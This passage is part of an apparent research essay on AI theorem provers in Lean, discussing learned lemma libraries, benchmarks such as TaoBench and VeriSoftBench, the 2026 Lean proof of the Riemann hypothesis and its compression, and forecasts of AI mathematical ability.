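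Most of the cost of building VeriBase came from solving the original tasks. If the solutions already exist, turning them into the two libraries costs only about $64, and the break-even number for GLM 5.2 falls to about 160. This is probably the best case for library learning. A company that verifies software every day has to produce the proofs anyway, so it should count only the extra cost of tidying and storing them.

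The library in ProofEvolve's Lean Workbook experiment looks much harder to justify if nobody needed the original proofs. Over three runs, the model with related examples solved 351 cases that it had failed without them. But the overall gain of 3.9 points amounts to only about 87 cases, so the model must also have failed on about 264 that it had solved without examples. These make up a quarter of its failures with examples, which suggests that retrying a failed theorem would succeed about a quarter of the time. Retrying about 16 theorems in every 100 would then match the library's gain. At that rate, the 9,584 attempts used to build the library could instead be used for retries that match its gain on roughly 60,000 new theorems. This estimate is rough because it assumes that all attempts take the same compute, but it shows how hard it is for a modest gain to justify building a large library.

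### Why the results differ

DreamProver's success evidently depends on more than a strong model. All the versions in its own comparison used the same model, but its imitation of LEGO-Prover's library proved only six more inequalities than having no library, while the full system proved 49 more. A strong model may still be necessary for library learning, since gpt-4o-mini may have been too weak to write general lemmas or to recognise when one applied.

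The size of a library may also affect whether it helps. DreamProver had fewer than 100 lemmas per subject and LEGO-Prover had thousands, which fits the utility problem. But VeriBase's general library helps even with 1,609 definitions and 3,239 theorems. VeriBase keeps only items that resemble something in at least three tasks, merges overlapping ones, and gives the model a search tool. For example, one solution contained a function for the whole numbers from 0 to n, but the library already had a more general one for the numbers from l to r. VeriBase left out the new function and generalised the new function's lemmas to fit the existing one. Mathlib's reviewers ask contributors for the same kind of change.

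VeriBase's developers also compared its lemmas with ones written by people. They took proofs from existing software projects, removed most of the human-written supporting theorems, and had VeriBase construct replacements. They kept the projects' definitions, so VeriBase had to find useful lemmas but not the concepts behind them. GLM 5.2 solved 81% of the test tasks with the replacements and 84% with the originals.

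A lemma library's usefulness may depend most on how closely the problems are related. In *CircuitProver*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested a learned library on 63 hardware designs, many of which do similar arithmetic. One stored lemma says that if each block of an adder computes its own sum and carry correctly, the whole adder is correct. For another adder made of blocks, the prover then has to check only a single block. With a limit of 40 rounds, the library raised the number of designs proved from 58 to 63. When the prover also had written advice from earlier proofs, the library raised it from 60 to 63. Yet average output fell only from 66,000 tokens to 61,700, a small saving to set against the work of building a library. The library also did not make up for a weaker model. The same system proved all 63 designs with Claude Opus 4.8 but only 31 with Claude Haiku 4.5.

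A prover without a library can also waste effort on closely related problems. In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026), the prover's library starts empty for each problem, and the prover re-proved the same general fact in over fifty runs. On the hardest problems, this repeated work could determine whether it finished within its budget. Even so, the paper recommends stronger automation over a special library of lemmas, since a fact doesn't need to be stored if a tactic can prove it instantly each time.

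### The missing comparison

An experiment could settle the matter by giving one strong model a long series of theorems and counting every token from the start. In one version, the model would build and use its own library. In a second, it would use the same number of tokens on more attempts and repairs. In a third, a good search engine would give it a list of mathlib theorems of the same length as the learned library. Researchers would compare how many theorems each version had proved at each token total.

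The researchers would need to repeat this with closely related theorems, with theorems from a single subject, and with a mixture of subjects. They could also include an artificial series whose useful lemmas they know in advance. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues recommend such a test because it can show whether a system found the right lemmas, as well as whether its score rose. To check that a lemma mattered, the researchers could remove it and rerun the proofs that cited it, since a model may cite a lemma it didn't need.

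If the learned library beat extra attempts only on closely related theorems, it would be useful for verifying software or developing a single theory, but not for competitions. If it did no better than the list from mathlib, the system would mainly be selecting results that people already had, and better search would provide the same benefit with fewer resources. If it clearly beat both alternatives using lemmas missing from mathlib, that would be much stronger evidence than we have now that provers need to discover abstractions themselves.

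## How well do provers work where the library stops?

A prover should do much worse on mathematics built from other definitions if mathlib accounts for most of its success, but it should handle them if the base model matters more, much as a mathematician can follow a textbook that uses unfamiliar terms.

### One textbook in two forms

*TaoBench* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 150 exercises from *Analysis I*, Terence Tao's undergraduate textbook. Tao's Lean version builds many basic concepts from scratch instead of taking them from mathlib. The researchers gave each prover an exercise along with the definitions needed to state it. They also had GPT-5.1 restate every exercise using mathlib's definitions. Human judges rated 108 of the restatements fully equivalent to the originals and 31 nearly so, and corrected the other 11.

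One exercise is about backwards induction. Suppose that whenever m + 1 has a property, so does m. If n has the property, then so does every number up to n. In mathlib's terms, the exercise looks roughly like this:

```lean
theorem backwards {n : ℕ} {P : ℕ → Prop}
    (down : ∀ m, P (m + 1) → P m) (top : P n) :
    ∀ m, m ≤ n → P m := by
  sorry
```

The following simplified version builds the numbers, addition and "at most" from scratch:

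```lean
inductive MyNat where
  | zero
  | succ (n : MyNat)

def MyNat.add : MyNat → MyNat → MyNat
  | .zero, m => m
  | .succ n, m => .succ (n.add m)

def MyNat.le (m n : MyNat) : Prop := ∃ a, n = m.add a

theorem my_backwards {n : MyNat} {P : MyNat → Prop}
    (down : ∀ m, P (.succ m) → P m) (top : P n) :
    ∀ m, m.le n → P m := by
  sorry
```

Here m is at most n if n = m + a for some a, and the natural proof is by induction on a. It needs the facts that m + 0 = m and that m + (b + 1) = (m + b) + 1. The definition of addition gives only 0 + m = m and (b + 1) + m = (b + m) + 1, so the prover has to prove each fact it needs by a separate induction. With mathlib's numbers, it can use existing lemmas and automated tactics. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B succeeded in 64 of 128 attempts at the mathlib version and in none of 128 at this one.

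The table shows how many of the 150 exercises each model solved. The specialised provers in the first five rows had 128 attempts per exercise, and the general models in the last three had eight.

| Model | Tao's definitions | Mathlib's definitions | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, without written reasoning | 57 | 82 | 16.7 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 62 | 104 | 28.0 |
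| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 56 | 106 | 33.3 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 74 | 109 | 23.3 |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 33 | 75 | 28.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 78 | 97 | 12.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69 | 91 | 14.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71 | 105 | 22.7 |

The specialised provers solved an average of 37.6% of the exercises with Tao's definitions, down from 63.5%, which is about two fifths fewer. Taylor and colleagues report this as a 26% drop, meaning 26 percentage points.

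Taylor and colleagues argue that unfamiliar definitions caused the drop, since the mathematics is equivalent in both forms. As further evidence, they compare exercises by how many of Tao's special definitions each one needs. On the 35 exercises that need none, the specialised provers solved 67% in Tao's form and 68% in mathlib's. On the 34 that need ten or more, the provers solved 6% in Tao's form and 53% in mathlib's.

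But equivalent statements can need different amounts of proof. The prompts contained the definitions needed to state each exercise but not all the lemmas that would help to prove it. In the backwards induction example, the prover has to deal with unfamiliar numbers and also prove facts that mathlib would have supplied. Exercises with more special definitions probably need more of these facts, so counting definitions doesn't separate the effect of unfamiliar definitions from the effect of missing lemmas.

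The drop is also concentrated in set theory, where Tao's definitions differ greatly from mathlib's. Set theory has 64 of the 150 exercises and accounts for 83% of the specialised provers' net loss. Their success rate fell from 76% to 26% there, compared with 54% to 46% in the other chapters combined. In the chapters on real numbers and continuous functions, it was slightly higher with Tao's definitions. Mathlib states limits in terms of filters, a very general way of describing nearness, while Tao uses the usual epsilon and delta. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved the squeeze theorem (a function trapped between two others with the same limit shares that limit) twice in 128 attempts with epsilon and delta, and never with filters. Two successes are only weak evidence that a more general definition may sometimes make an easy proof harder to find.

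### Do better models close the gap?

Later models don't seem to have published TaoBench scores, but the original results suggest that better models have less trouble with Tao's definitions. The 32-billion-parameter version of Goedel-Prover-V2 solved only 2 percentage points more than the 8-billion version with mathlib's definitions, but 12 points more with Tao's. Including the definitions in the prompt also raised the larger model's total from 46 exercises to 74, while the much weaker Kimina-Prover went only from 30 to 33.

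All three general models also lost less than any specialised prover that wrote out its reasoning, though DeepSeek-V3.2 did so only narrowly. The specialised provers' narrow training is a plausible explanation. *LAMP* (2026) notes that such provers learn mainly from competition problems and fixed snapshots of mathlib.

Provers can also fail when the statement is unfamiliar but the library is the same. For *MathAdv* (2026), Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues had experts rewrite 30 problems so that they looked different but needed the same reasoning. For example, a problem about all weighted averages of three points became one about the smallest convex set containing them. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved the original but not the rewritten version of six problems, and the reverse never happened. Mathlib was available for both versions, so gaps in the library probably don't explain the difference, although 30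 problems is a small sample.

In *AIPROVER*, Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 771 theorems with no public Lean version. Most came from the library of Mizar, an older proof assistant, and 71 came from a textbook on bounded arithmetic, a branch of logic. Each system received a theorem, its proof and the relevant definitions in ordinary language, and had four attempts to write it all in Lean. The table gives the percentage of theorems for which each system produced a complete proof of a statement that AI judges considered faithful.

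| System | Algebra | Logic and foundations | Number theory | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 19.5 | 9.3 | 31.0 | 14.8 |
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 54.5 | 33.3 | 57.0 | 41.9 |
| The same, with Numina-Lean-Agent | 77.0 | 70.1 | 75.0 | 72.5 |
| The same, with AIProver | 95.0 | 70.7 | 92.0 | 79.8 |

In Claude Code, which lets a model edit files and run programs, replacing Opus 4.7 with Opus 5 nearly tripled the overall score, and the largest relative gain was in logic and foundations, the weakest field. Numina-Lean-Agent, which adds tools and procedures for working in Lean, raised the score by another 31 points without changing the model. AIProver raised it further, but it includes a second model trained on theorems from the same fields. These large gains came without any addition to mathlib, which supports the view that much of the weakness outside the library comes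 from the model and the software around it. However, the systems had human proofs to follow, so the scores don't measure how well they would find proofs in these fields by themselves.

*SorryDB* (2026) illustrates what adapting can involve with a Lean project on Brownian motion, a model of random movement, that needed a routine fact about the continuity of a squared quantity. Goedel-Prover outlined a proof but left every part unproved because it couldn't find the necessary lemmas. Gemini with a search tool cited a lemma that doesn't exist. Gemini, when allowed to correct its errors, also found no suitable lemma but proved the fact directly in a few lines.

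### Taking lemmas away and putting them back

Researchers can test whether missing lemmas hold provers back by removing lemmas from a project and then giving the same model replacements. *VeriBase* compared human and machine-built lemmas this way on tasks from *VeriSoftBench* (2026), a collection of Lean proofs about software. Without replacements, three models solved an average of 56.3% of the test tasks, with half an hour per task. With the lemmas that VeriBase had built from other tasks in the collection, the average rose to 77.0%. GLM 5.2 rose from 62% to 81%, almost as high as with the human lemmas.

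VeriBase builds a library by solving a set of tasks and then generalising the solutions. For example, one solution sorted numbers by their last digit. VeriBase separated out the step that inserts a number into a sorted list, and replaced "last digit" with any function that gives each item a value to sort by. It then had to restate and prove again, for the new function, the lemma that insertion neither loses nor duplicates items. VeriBase always generalises a function before the theorems about it, and Lean checks the result.

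In the final stage, called harvesting, VeriBase adds the new functions and theorems to the library. It skips or merges any that overlap with existing entries, as it did with the ranges of whole numbers. Merging can change the inputs of a function that dozens of theorems use, so VeriBase updates those theorems and the files that import them, recompiles everything affected, and repairs or undoes any change that fails.

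As in DreamProver's experiments, tidying the library mattered more than its size. On VeriContest, a set of programming problems, GLM 5.2 achieved the following success rates:

| What the model could search | Entries | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 69% |
| Original solutions | 37,603 | 72% |
| Library without generalisation | 9,964 | 71% |
| Library without harvesting | 17,145 | 65% |
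| Functions only | 2,042 | 75% |
| Theorems only | 1,399 | 74% |
| Full library | 5,940 | 85% |

The model did worse with the library without harvesting than with no library, which is another case of the utility problem. Functions alone and theorems alone each added about five points, but together they added 16. Library functions probably help much more when the model doesn't have to prove their basic properties.

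The VeriSoftBench result shows that missing lemmas can lower an unchanged model's score by about 20 percentage points, a little less than the average drop on TaoBench. The test somewhat favours the library, because VeriBase built it from tasks in the same software projects. With more than the half hour allowed, the models might also have proved some of the lemmas themselves. But supporters of strong models can also cite this result, because a language model wrote the replacement lemmas for about $19 in total. DreamProver's lemmas likewise brought gains in plane geometry and learning theory. A shortage of lemmas therefore limits a given attempt, but an AI system can often supply the missing lemmas if it has the definitions and enough time.

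The same approach could show how much of the TaoBench drop comes from missing lemmas. Researchers could give the original provers all the lemmas that Tao's book proves before each exercise. If the provers recovered most of the 50 points they lost in set theory, missing lemmas would have been the main cause of that drop. To measure the effect of unfamiliarity separately, they could copy part of mathlib, including its lemmas, and give everything new names and different but equivalent definitions. The provers would then have every lemma they needed but recognise none of them, so any drop would come from unfamiliarity. Running both tests on old and new models would show which of the two problems shrinks as models improve.

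### Theorems that nobody can state yet

A prover can prove a missing lemma, but it can't start on a theorem until someone has defined the concepts in it. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, examined 207 papers that this leading journal published between 2020 and mid-2026. They rated how hard each main result would be to state in Lean, from 1 (mathlib already had every concept involved) to 5 (the definitions would be a major research project). Only 40 papers got a 1, and 30 got a 5. The team then spent ten months writing statements by hand for 50 of the papers, beginning with the easiest. The table shows some of the subjects (a paper can count towards several).

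| Subject | Papers | Stated in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorics | 13 | 8 |
| Convex and discrete geometry | 10 | 6 |
| Number theory | 50 | 20 |
| Algebraic geometry | 54 | 8 |
| Differential geometry | 27 | 3 |
| Partial differential equations | 29 | 2 |
| Topological groups and Lie groups | 16 | 0 |

These figures partly reflect which papers the team chose. But Browning and colleagues also say that theorems in several large areas, including Riemannian geometry and Lie theory, are often practically impossible to state with mathlib as it is.

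Provers did well once the statements existed. Within seven weeks of the release, AI systems had proved 40 of the 50, including 28 of the 36 with a rating of 1 and all 11 with a rating of 2. Theorems that needed a few extra definitions were apparently no harder to prove once people had written those definitions. This was not a controlled test, because the developers chose their own budgets and could help their systems, and the original proofs were already in print.

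Benchmarks tend to hide this limit because their problems must be stated in Lean. Problems for the AI formalization leaderboard on Lean's website are supposed to use mostly mathlib's existing definitions, with at most a page or so of additions. Yuan and colleagues left 23 of their 321 problems out of the Lean test because of gaps in mathlib. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore little evidence of how well a prover works in fields that mathlib lacks.

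Coverage can also change quickly. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (Coretto, 2026) found only one module on statistics, about decision theory, in the February 2026 version of mathlib. To formalise five classical results, Coretto had to prove some missing theorems, assume others, and restate a few that mathlib had in an unsuitable form. Three general statistics libraries appeared outside mathlib in the same year. One, StatLean, relies on 44 axioms, most of which are standard results that its contributors have not yet proved in Lean.

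### Building a whole theory

Min, He and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Level Autoformalization*, argue that AI systems should learn to fill these gaps by translating whole theories into formal code, instead of one statement at a time. They illustrate the work with Pythagoras's theorem, in a system built for Euclid's geometry:

- The foundation consists of basic objects and relations, such as points and lying on the same side of a line, with axioms about them.
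- Further definitions combine these into angles and triangles.
- Notation, lemmas and tactics make statements readable and proofs manageable.
- Only then comes the theorem itself.

The best method they describe translated 71.4% of such theorem statements correctly, but people had already built everything those statements depended on. That groundwork can take most of the effort. Formalising the proof of the Kepler conjecture took 11 years, largely because the team had to build the definitions and supporting lemmas. An AI-assisted project formalised a strong form of the prime number theorem in three weeks, but mathlib already had the underlying analysis, and people had divided the proof into small lemmas in advance.

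Min and colleagues knew of no method that attempted the lower layers, but that already looks dated. Jana and colleagues mention a system from Meta that has formalised 26 textbooks, although its developers consider human involvement essential. The certified Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis also included a new theory built for it.

Definitions are still harder to automate than proofs because the kernel can't check whether they are the intended ones. Browning and colleagues reviewed all 50 of their statements by hand, but a later audit by AI models found mistakes in the Lean code for 11 papers. AI systems can therefore help check definitions, but they don't yet write them as well as they write proofs. Jana and colleagues cite an expert review of Claude's Fermat formalisation, which found that Claude was good at repairing individual proofs but wrote poor definitions.

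## What the large proofs of 2026 show about libraries

A prover can build a theory that mathlib lacks. The largest example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, developed with Claude. He released it on 20 November 2026 as a Lean library of 17.4 million lines in 175,187 files. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, notes that this is probably more Lean code than people had ever written.

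The zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the points where it equals 0, determine how regularly the prime numbers occur. Under the hypothesis, every zero lies on the vertical line where the real part is 1/2, except for the easily found zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The library proves this and a similar theorem for Dirichlet L-functions, which help count the primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, ….

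### What the Riemann library contains

The proof starts from definitions that people had already written. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe how they added the theory of these functions to mathlib, including the formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis. Even stating the hypothesis takes a lot of groundwork. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) exported the library's five main theorems without their proofs, and the export had 51,692 declarations (Lean's internal definitions and theorems), compared with about 1.47 million for the complete proof.

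*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components and summarises it in three stages:

- The first stage proves that certain weighted sums over primes never rise far above their expected values within some very long ranges of numbers.
- The second shows that a zero to the right of the line would be incompatible with this bound.
- The third uses a symmetry of the zeta function to rule out zeros to the left as well.

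Nearly all the difficulty is in the first stage. It uses theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another, and Galois representations, which use matrices to describe symmetries among the roots of equations. The other two stages need only the bound, and Lean's kernel has checked them separately with the bound as an assumption.

Volunteers set up a project called rh-trim to map and shrink the code. They found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the library, according to *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), an article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI. The rest of the library builds tools for that argument, including many established theories that mathlib lacks.

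*The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* gives the length of the longest chain of module imports as 203. If we sort the modules into 203 levels, the average level has over 860 modules, so the library is much broader than it is deep. Every module except the one with the final theorems is imported by at least one other module, but some lemmas may still be unused, since files often import far more than they need.

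The modules are short, averaging 99 lines compared with roughly 280 in mathlib. The treemap also shows how much of each module repeats the previous one in the same directory. This detects copying between neighbouring modules well, but it would miss an argument repeated in different words or in distant directories. The later shortening of the library gives a better idea of how much of the code was avoidable.

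### From 17 million lines to 76,000

The volunteers first tried to delete code that the final theorems never use. This removed only about 8% of the library, and the trimmed version never compiled. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, released a rewritten proof that he had produced with colleagues and Claude. It comes in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the rewritten proof's theorem statements are identical to the originals and that six kernels accepted the compact edition.

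The compact edition has about 113,000 lines in total, which is about 154 times fewer than the original's 17.4 million. Dividing by 76,000 instead gives a reduction of about 229 times, but that count leaves out the compact edition's comments and blank lines. Almost all of the reduction came from having fewer files. The number of files fell from 175,187 to about 790, while their average length rose from 99 lines to about 143.

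Sernau said he could not reveal much about the method. In the remarks that Jay quotes, he describes "unrolling definitions" to get a long, flat proof, simplifying it, and then "rolling them back up". This let him simplify across module boundaries. But he said that some parts needed completely different arguments, for example to remove everything connected with Vandiver's conjecture, a separate problem in number theory. The reduction therefore came partly from new mathematics, though he doesn't say how much.

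A small invented example shows why expanding definitions can reveal waste that deleting unused code would miss.

```lean
-- File 1
def up (n : Nat) : Nat := n + 3

-- File 2
def down (n : Nat) : Nat := n - 3

-- File 3
def roundTrip (n : Nat) : Nat := down (up n)

theorem roundTrip_add (m n : Nat) :
    roundTrip (m + n) = roundTrip m + roundTrip n := by
  unfold roundTrip up down
  omega
```

`roundTrip n` expands to (n + 3) − 3, so the function just returns n, and we can delete it along with every lemma about it. This is easy to miss because no single file looks wasteful, and if a later proof cites `roundTrip_add`, all of this code is in use.

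Real cases must be far harder to spot, but they can have the same effect. A poorly chosen definition needs its own supporting lemmas, and later modules that use it need more lemmas. The kernel accepts all these lemmas because they are true.

Sernau's method resembles cut elimination, which replaces each use of a lemma with its proof. Expanding the whole library down to Lean's primitive symbols would produce an impossibly long text, so he and Claude presumably expanded only selected parts. Like the program by Hetzl and colleagues that extracts lemmas from long cut-free proofs, they needed a finished proof to start from. With the shorter library, the original search might have taken much less computation, but perhaps nobody could have designed that library before the long proof existed.

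The short proof also doesn't seem to depend on one company's model. Jay quotes a user who was rewriting the proof with a single GPT-6.2 Sol agent on a $100 ChatGPT plan. The user estimated that the rewrite was about 70% complete at 35,000 lines. At that rate, the full proof would be about 50,000 lines.

### OpenAI's October results

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. (Quanta Magazine later gave the total as 377 results.) *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

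OpenAI said that most of its October results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). Its earlier work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, had used 10,000 agents and cost millions of dollars, according to a Scientific American article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Most of the October results evidently didn't need a large team of agents to build a shared pool of lemmas.

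The large proofs of 2026 draw on a great deal of published work. In *Cited by AGI*, DePue counted 16,576 references to 9,399 human authors, or about 23 references per paper. Some authors are cited across many subjects. Papers on 40 of the 372 problems cite Paul Erdős, and papers on 36 cite Terence Tao. The most cited author, Osamu Fujino, has 120 citations, but they come from papers on only 12 problems.

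A citation doesn't prove that an argument depends on the cited work, and the model may have recalled a theorem from its weights and found the reference afterwards. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, so for most of the others we can't tell whether it did.

Some of the new results build on one another. One paper proves that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and four other papers in the release cite it. Another paper resolves Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions by proving that no algorithm can decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Its 62-page proof relies on two other results from the release.

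The release therefore worked to some extent as a library, even though it consists mostly of ordinary papers. But it is less safe to build on than mathlib. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, and Leech and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results. A mistake in either of the results the Hilbert proof relies on could invalidate that proof too.

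The theorem about zeros above 7/8 was an exception to OpenAI's usual procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of computation. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) notes that it was also exceptional because human experts had unpacked its proof. The result most useful to the other papers may have been one of those that took the most computation, much as Seed-Prover's hardest lemmas were often its most valuable.

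### Claude's result on the zeros of the zeta function

In August, before the Riemann hypothesis was settled, Anthropic reported a partial result. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, and an unreleased version of Claude raised this bound to 67.2%. A staff member who was not a mathematician had asked Claude to attempt the full hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. When the staff member asked it to try again, it coordinated about 60 subagents for a day and a half. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens.

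The proof combines published results in a new way. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery introduced techniques for studying the zeros, but they assumed the Riemann hypothesis. Recent papers by Aryan and by Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh removed that assumption. Claude combined these papers with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. Claude's new step was to treat all the zeros together in one algebraic expression, in which zeros on the line contribute positively and zeros off it contribute negatively.

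Claude then used an inequality to show that many contributions must be positive. A simple version is that if a list of numbers has a positive sum T and their squares sum to Q, then at least T²/Q of the numbers are positive. For 3, 3 and −1, T is 5 and Q is 19, so T²/Q is about 1.3 and at least two of the numbers must be positive. Such inequalities are elementary. The hard part was choosing an expression that fit such an inequality and whose two sums could be estimated with the published methods.

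Subagents tested claims against known zeros, reviewed one another's work and proved the result again from scratch. They also downloaded 54 papers, but Anthropic says this was to check whether someone had already found the result. Its account doesn't explain how Claude first found the papers it built on. The Lean proof came later, so there is no sign that searching mathlib helped find the argument.

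### Accumulation or model strength?

These results can support the view that stored mathematics drives progress. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that, in the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's assessment, the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. In a guide to the proof, Rubinstein includes a census of the published results it uses. The mathematician Tim Gowers made a similar point about OpenAI's earlier solution of the unit distance problem, writing that the model had used "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans" (quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*).

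But most of this mathematics was in papers and books, and a model could also have learned it in training. Mathlib supplied the definition of the zeta function and much basic theory, but Claude itself had to write most of the advanced theory in Lean. The Riemann proof is therefore much better evidence for the value of accumulated human mathematics than for that of a large formal library with good search.

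Supporters of the third view can point out that earlier models and every number theorist could have learned from nearly all the same literature, yet did not find these proofs. They can add that Claude succeeded with a library that a rewrite later shortened by more than 99%. Good organisation evidently wasn't essential for proving the theorem, although it might have greatly reduced the work.

Human guidance complicates this argument. Torres reports that Quanta Magazine contrasted Alpöge's months of expert guidance with the single prompts behind most of OpenAI's results. The magazine later wrote that the Riemann proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have required its guide's expertise. Alpöge may have made some of the important choices of concepts and lemmas, so it would be a mistake to credit the whole library to a model alone.

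Even a very strong model had to store results during the project, because 17 million lines are far too many to fit in its context. Each module could then cite lemmas from earlier modules. This is firm evidence that lemmas are worth storing while a system works on a very large problem, a point that supporters of strong models already accept.

Evidence of reuse between problems is harder to find. Claude's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem also needs Galois representations, but the Riemann library depends directly only on mathlib, as the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed. Any theory that both proofs need and mathlib lacks must therefore exist in two places. Claude may have copied code from one project to the other, which would be soft reuse, or it may have written the same theory twice.

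These proofs give less support to the first view. Claude wrote thousands of definitions, but we don't know which of them, if any, are valuable new abstractions. Williams thinks the proof is too long, broad and rough for anyone to say yet whether it contains ideas useful elsewhere. The shorter editions should make that easier to judge.

None of these projects included a comparison run without the library. To measure the library's contribution, Anthropic would have to give the same model the same budget under several conditions, for example without mathlib's theory of L-functions, without access to published papers, or with its own stored lemmas deleted after each session. The model would also have to have been trained before the proof came out, since a newer one might have memorized it. Such runs would probably cost too much for a proof of this size.

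OpenAI's unsolved problems would be better for such a test. About 3,600 of the original 4,000 remained after the October release. OpenAI could randomly choose half of them and let the model search the new results while it tried again. The model would try the other half with the same amount of computation but no access to those results. If it solved clearly more problems in the first half, the accumulated results would have helped.

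Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that an average result costs $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost about the same, the whole experiment would cost between $360,000 and $3.6 million. A company that spent millions on the Navier–Stokes problem alone could afford that.

### Can this code enter mathlib?

Mathlib could not have accepted the original Riemann library, because Alpöge released it without a licence allowing others to reuse the code. Only one of its files had comments. Sernau's version has the same open-source licence as mathlib, and its readable edition includes documentation and a guide to the code. But no mathematician had read Sernau's version in full when it came out, and no paper accompanied it. Rubinstein's guide, written with AI help, is 265 pages long, but in it the central inequality still depends on 13 unproved claims.

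Reviewing this material for Mathlib would take a long time. Mathlib grew to 2.3 million lines in about nine years, an average of roughly 256,000 lines a year. At that rate, if its volunteers added nothing else, they would need about 68 years to add the original library, nearly two years for the readable edition and five months for the compact one. Reviewers may now work faster than this average suggests.

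The compact edition would probably need extensive rewriting first. Sernau and Claude designed it to be as short as possible, so it may state a lemma only for the cases that one proof needs, like `top3` in the earlier example. Mathlib's reviewers would ask for more general versions, which could lengthen the library again.

Reviewers would also have to deal with duplication. If the Riemann and Fermat libraries define Galois representations differently, lemmas about one won't immediately work with the other. Someone would have to choose one definition, translate the lemmas and repair the proofs that depend on them. VeriBase has automated this kind of merging on a much smaller scale.

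Adding one theory at a time may make more sense than importing the whole proof, because the supporting theories could help with many other theorems, while the final argument serves only a few. Mathlib's volunteers could start with a theory that several projects need and have an AI system rewrite it under their direction. They would then spend most of their time deciding whether the definitions and main lemmas are right, instead of reading every line of every proof.

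Accepted code also needs upkeep, because Lean and mathlib keep changing. The original Riemann library used Lean 4.33.1. When Sutherland tried a checker that came with version 4.36.0, it could not read the older version's core files. A finished proof can stay on its old version forever, but newer projects will then have difficulty importing it. If the proof were part of mathlib, volunteers would have to keep it working after each change, and a change to a basic definition could affect modules hundreds of steps up the import chain.

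AI systems could take on much of this work. Claude wrote all the code and documentation in Sernau's editions, with direction and advice from people. A smaller library is also much easier to maintain. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud machine. If mathlib is already compiled, the new version takes one or two hours on a computer with 12 processor cores and 24 gigabytes of memory.

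The proof can be useful without being added to mathlib. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and anyone who formalizes one can state that assumption using mathlib's definition. If their project uses a compatible version of Lean, they can then import Sernau's library and replace the assumption with the proved theorem.

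## What libraries imply for forecasts of mathematical ability

Before 2026, most forecasters thought AI was more than a decade away from proving something like the Riemann hypothesis. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's agents solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Forecasters should start to account for stored results if these helped the agents solve it earlier than expected, but otherwise they may do just as well by following the trend in AI models and compute.

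### The forecasting record

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. In August 2025 he predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had also given AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027.

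Experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly forecasts AI progress, were similarly cautious about open problems. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median forecasts, made in the summer of 2025, of a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Some experts gave low figures for the earlier dates because at least two years must pass between publishing a solution and receiving the prize, so the forecasts partly reflect the prize's rules.

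Not all forecasts were too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey by the AI Digest, which recruited most of the 421 respondents through its newsletter and social media. Many were junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But much of this accuracy was due to the release of OpenAI's o3 while the survey was open, which raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was around 30% too low among responses made before the release and around 10% too high among those made afterwards. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), when FrontierMath launched, people felt that machines would not pass 5% for years.

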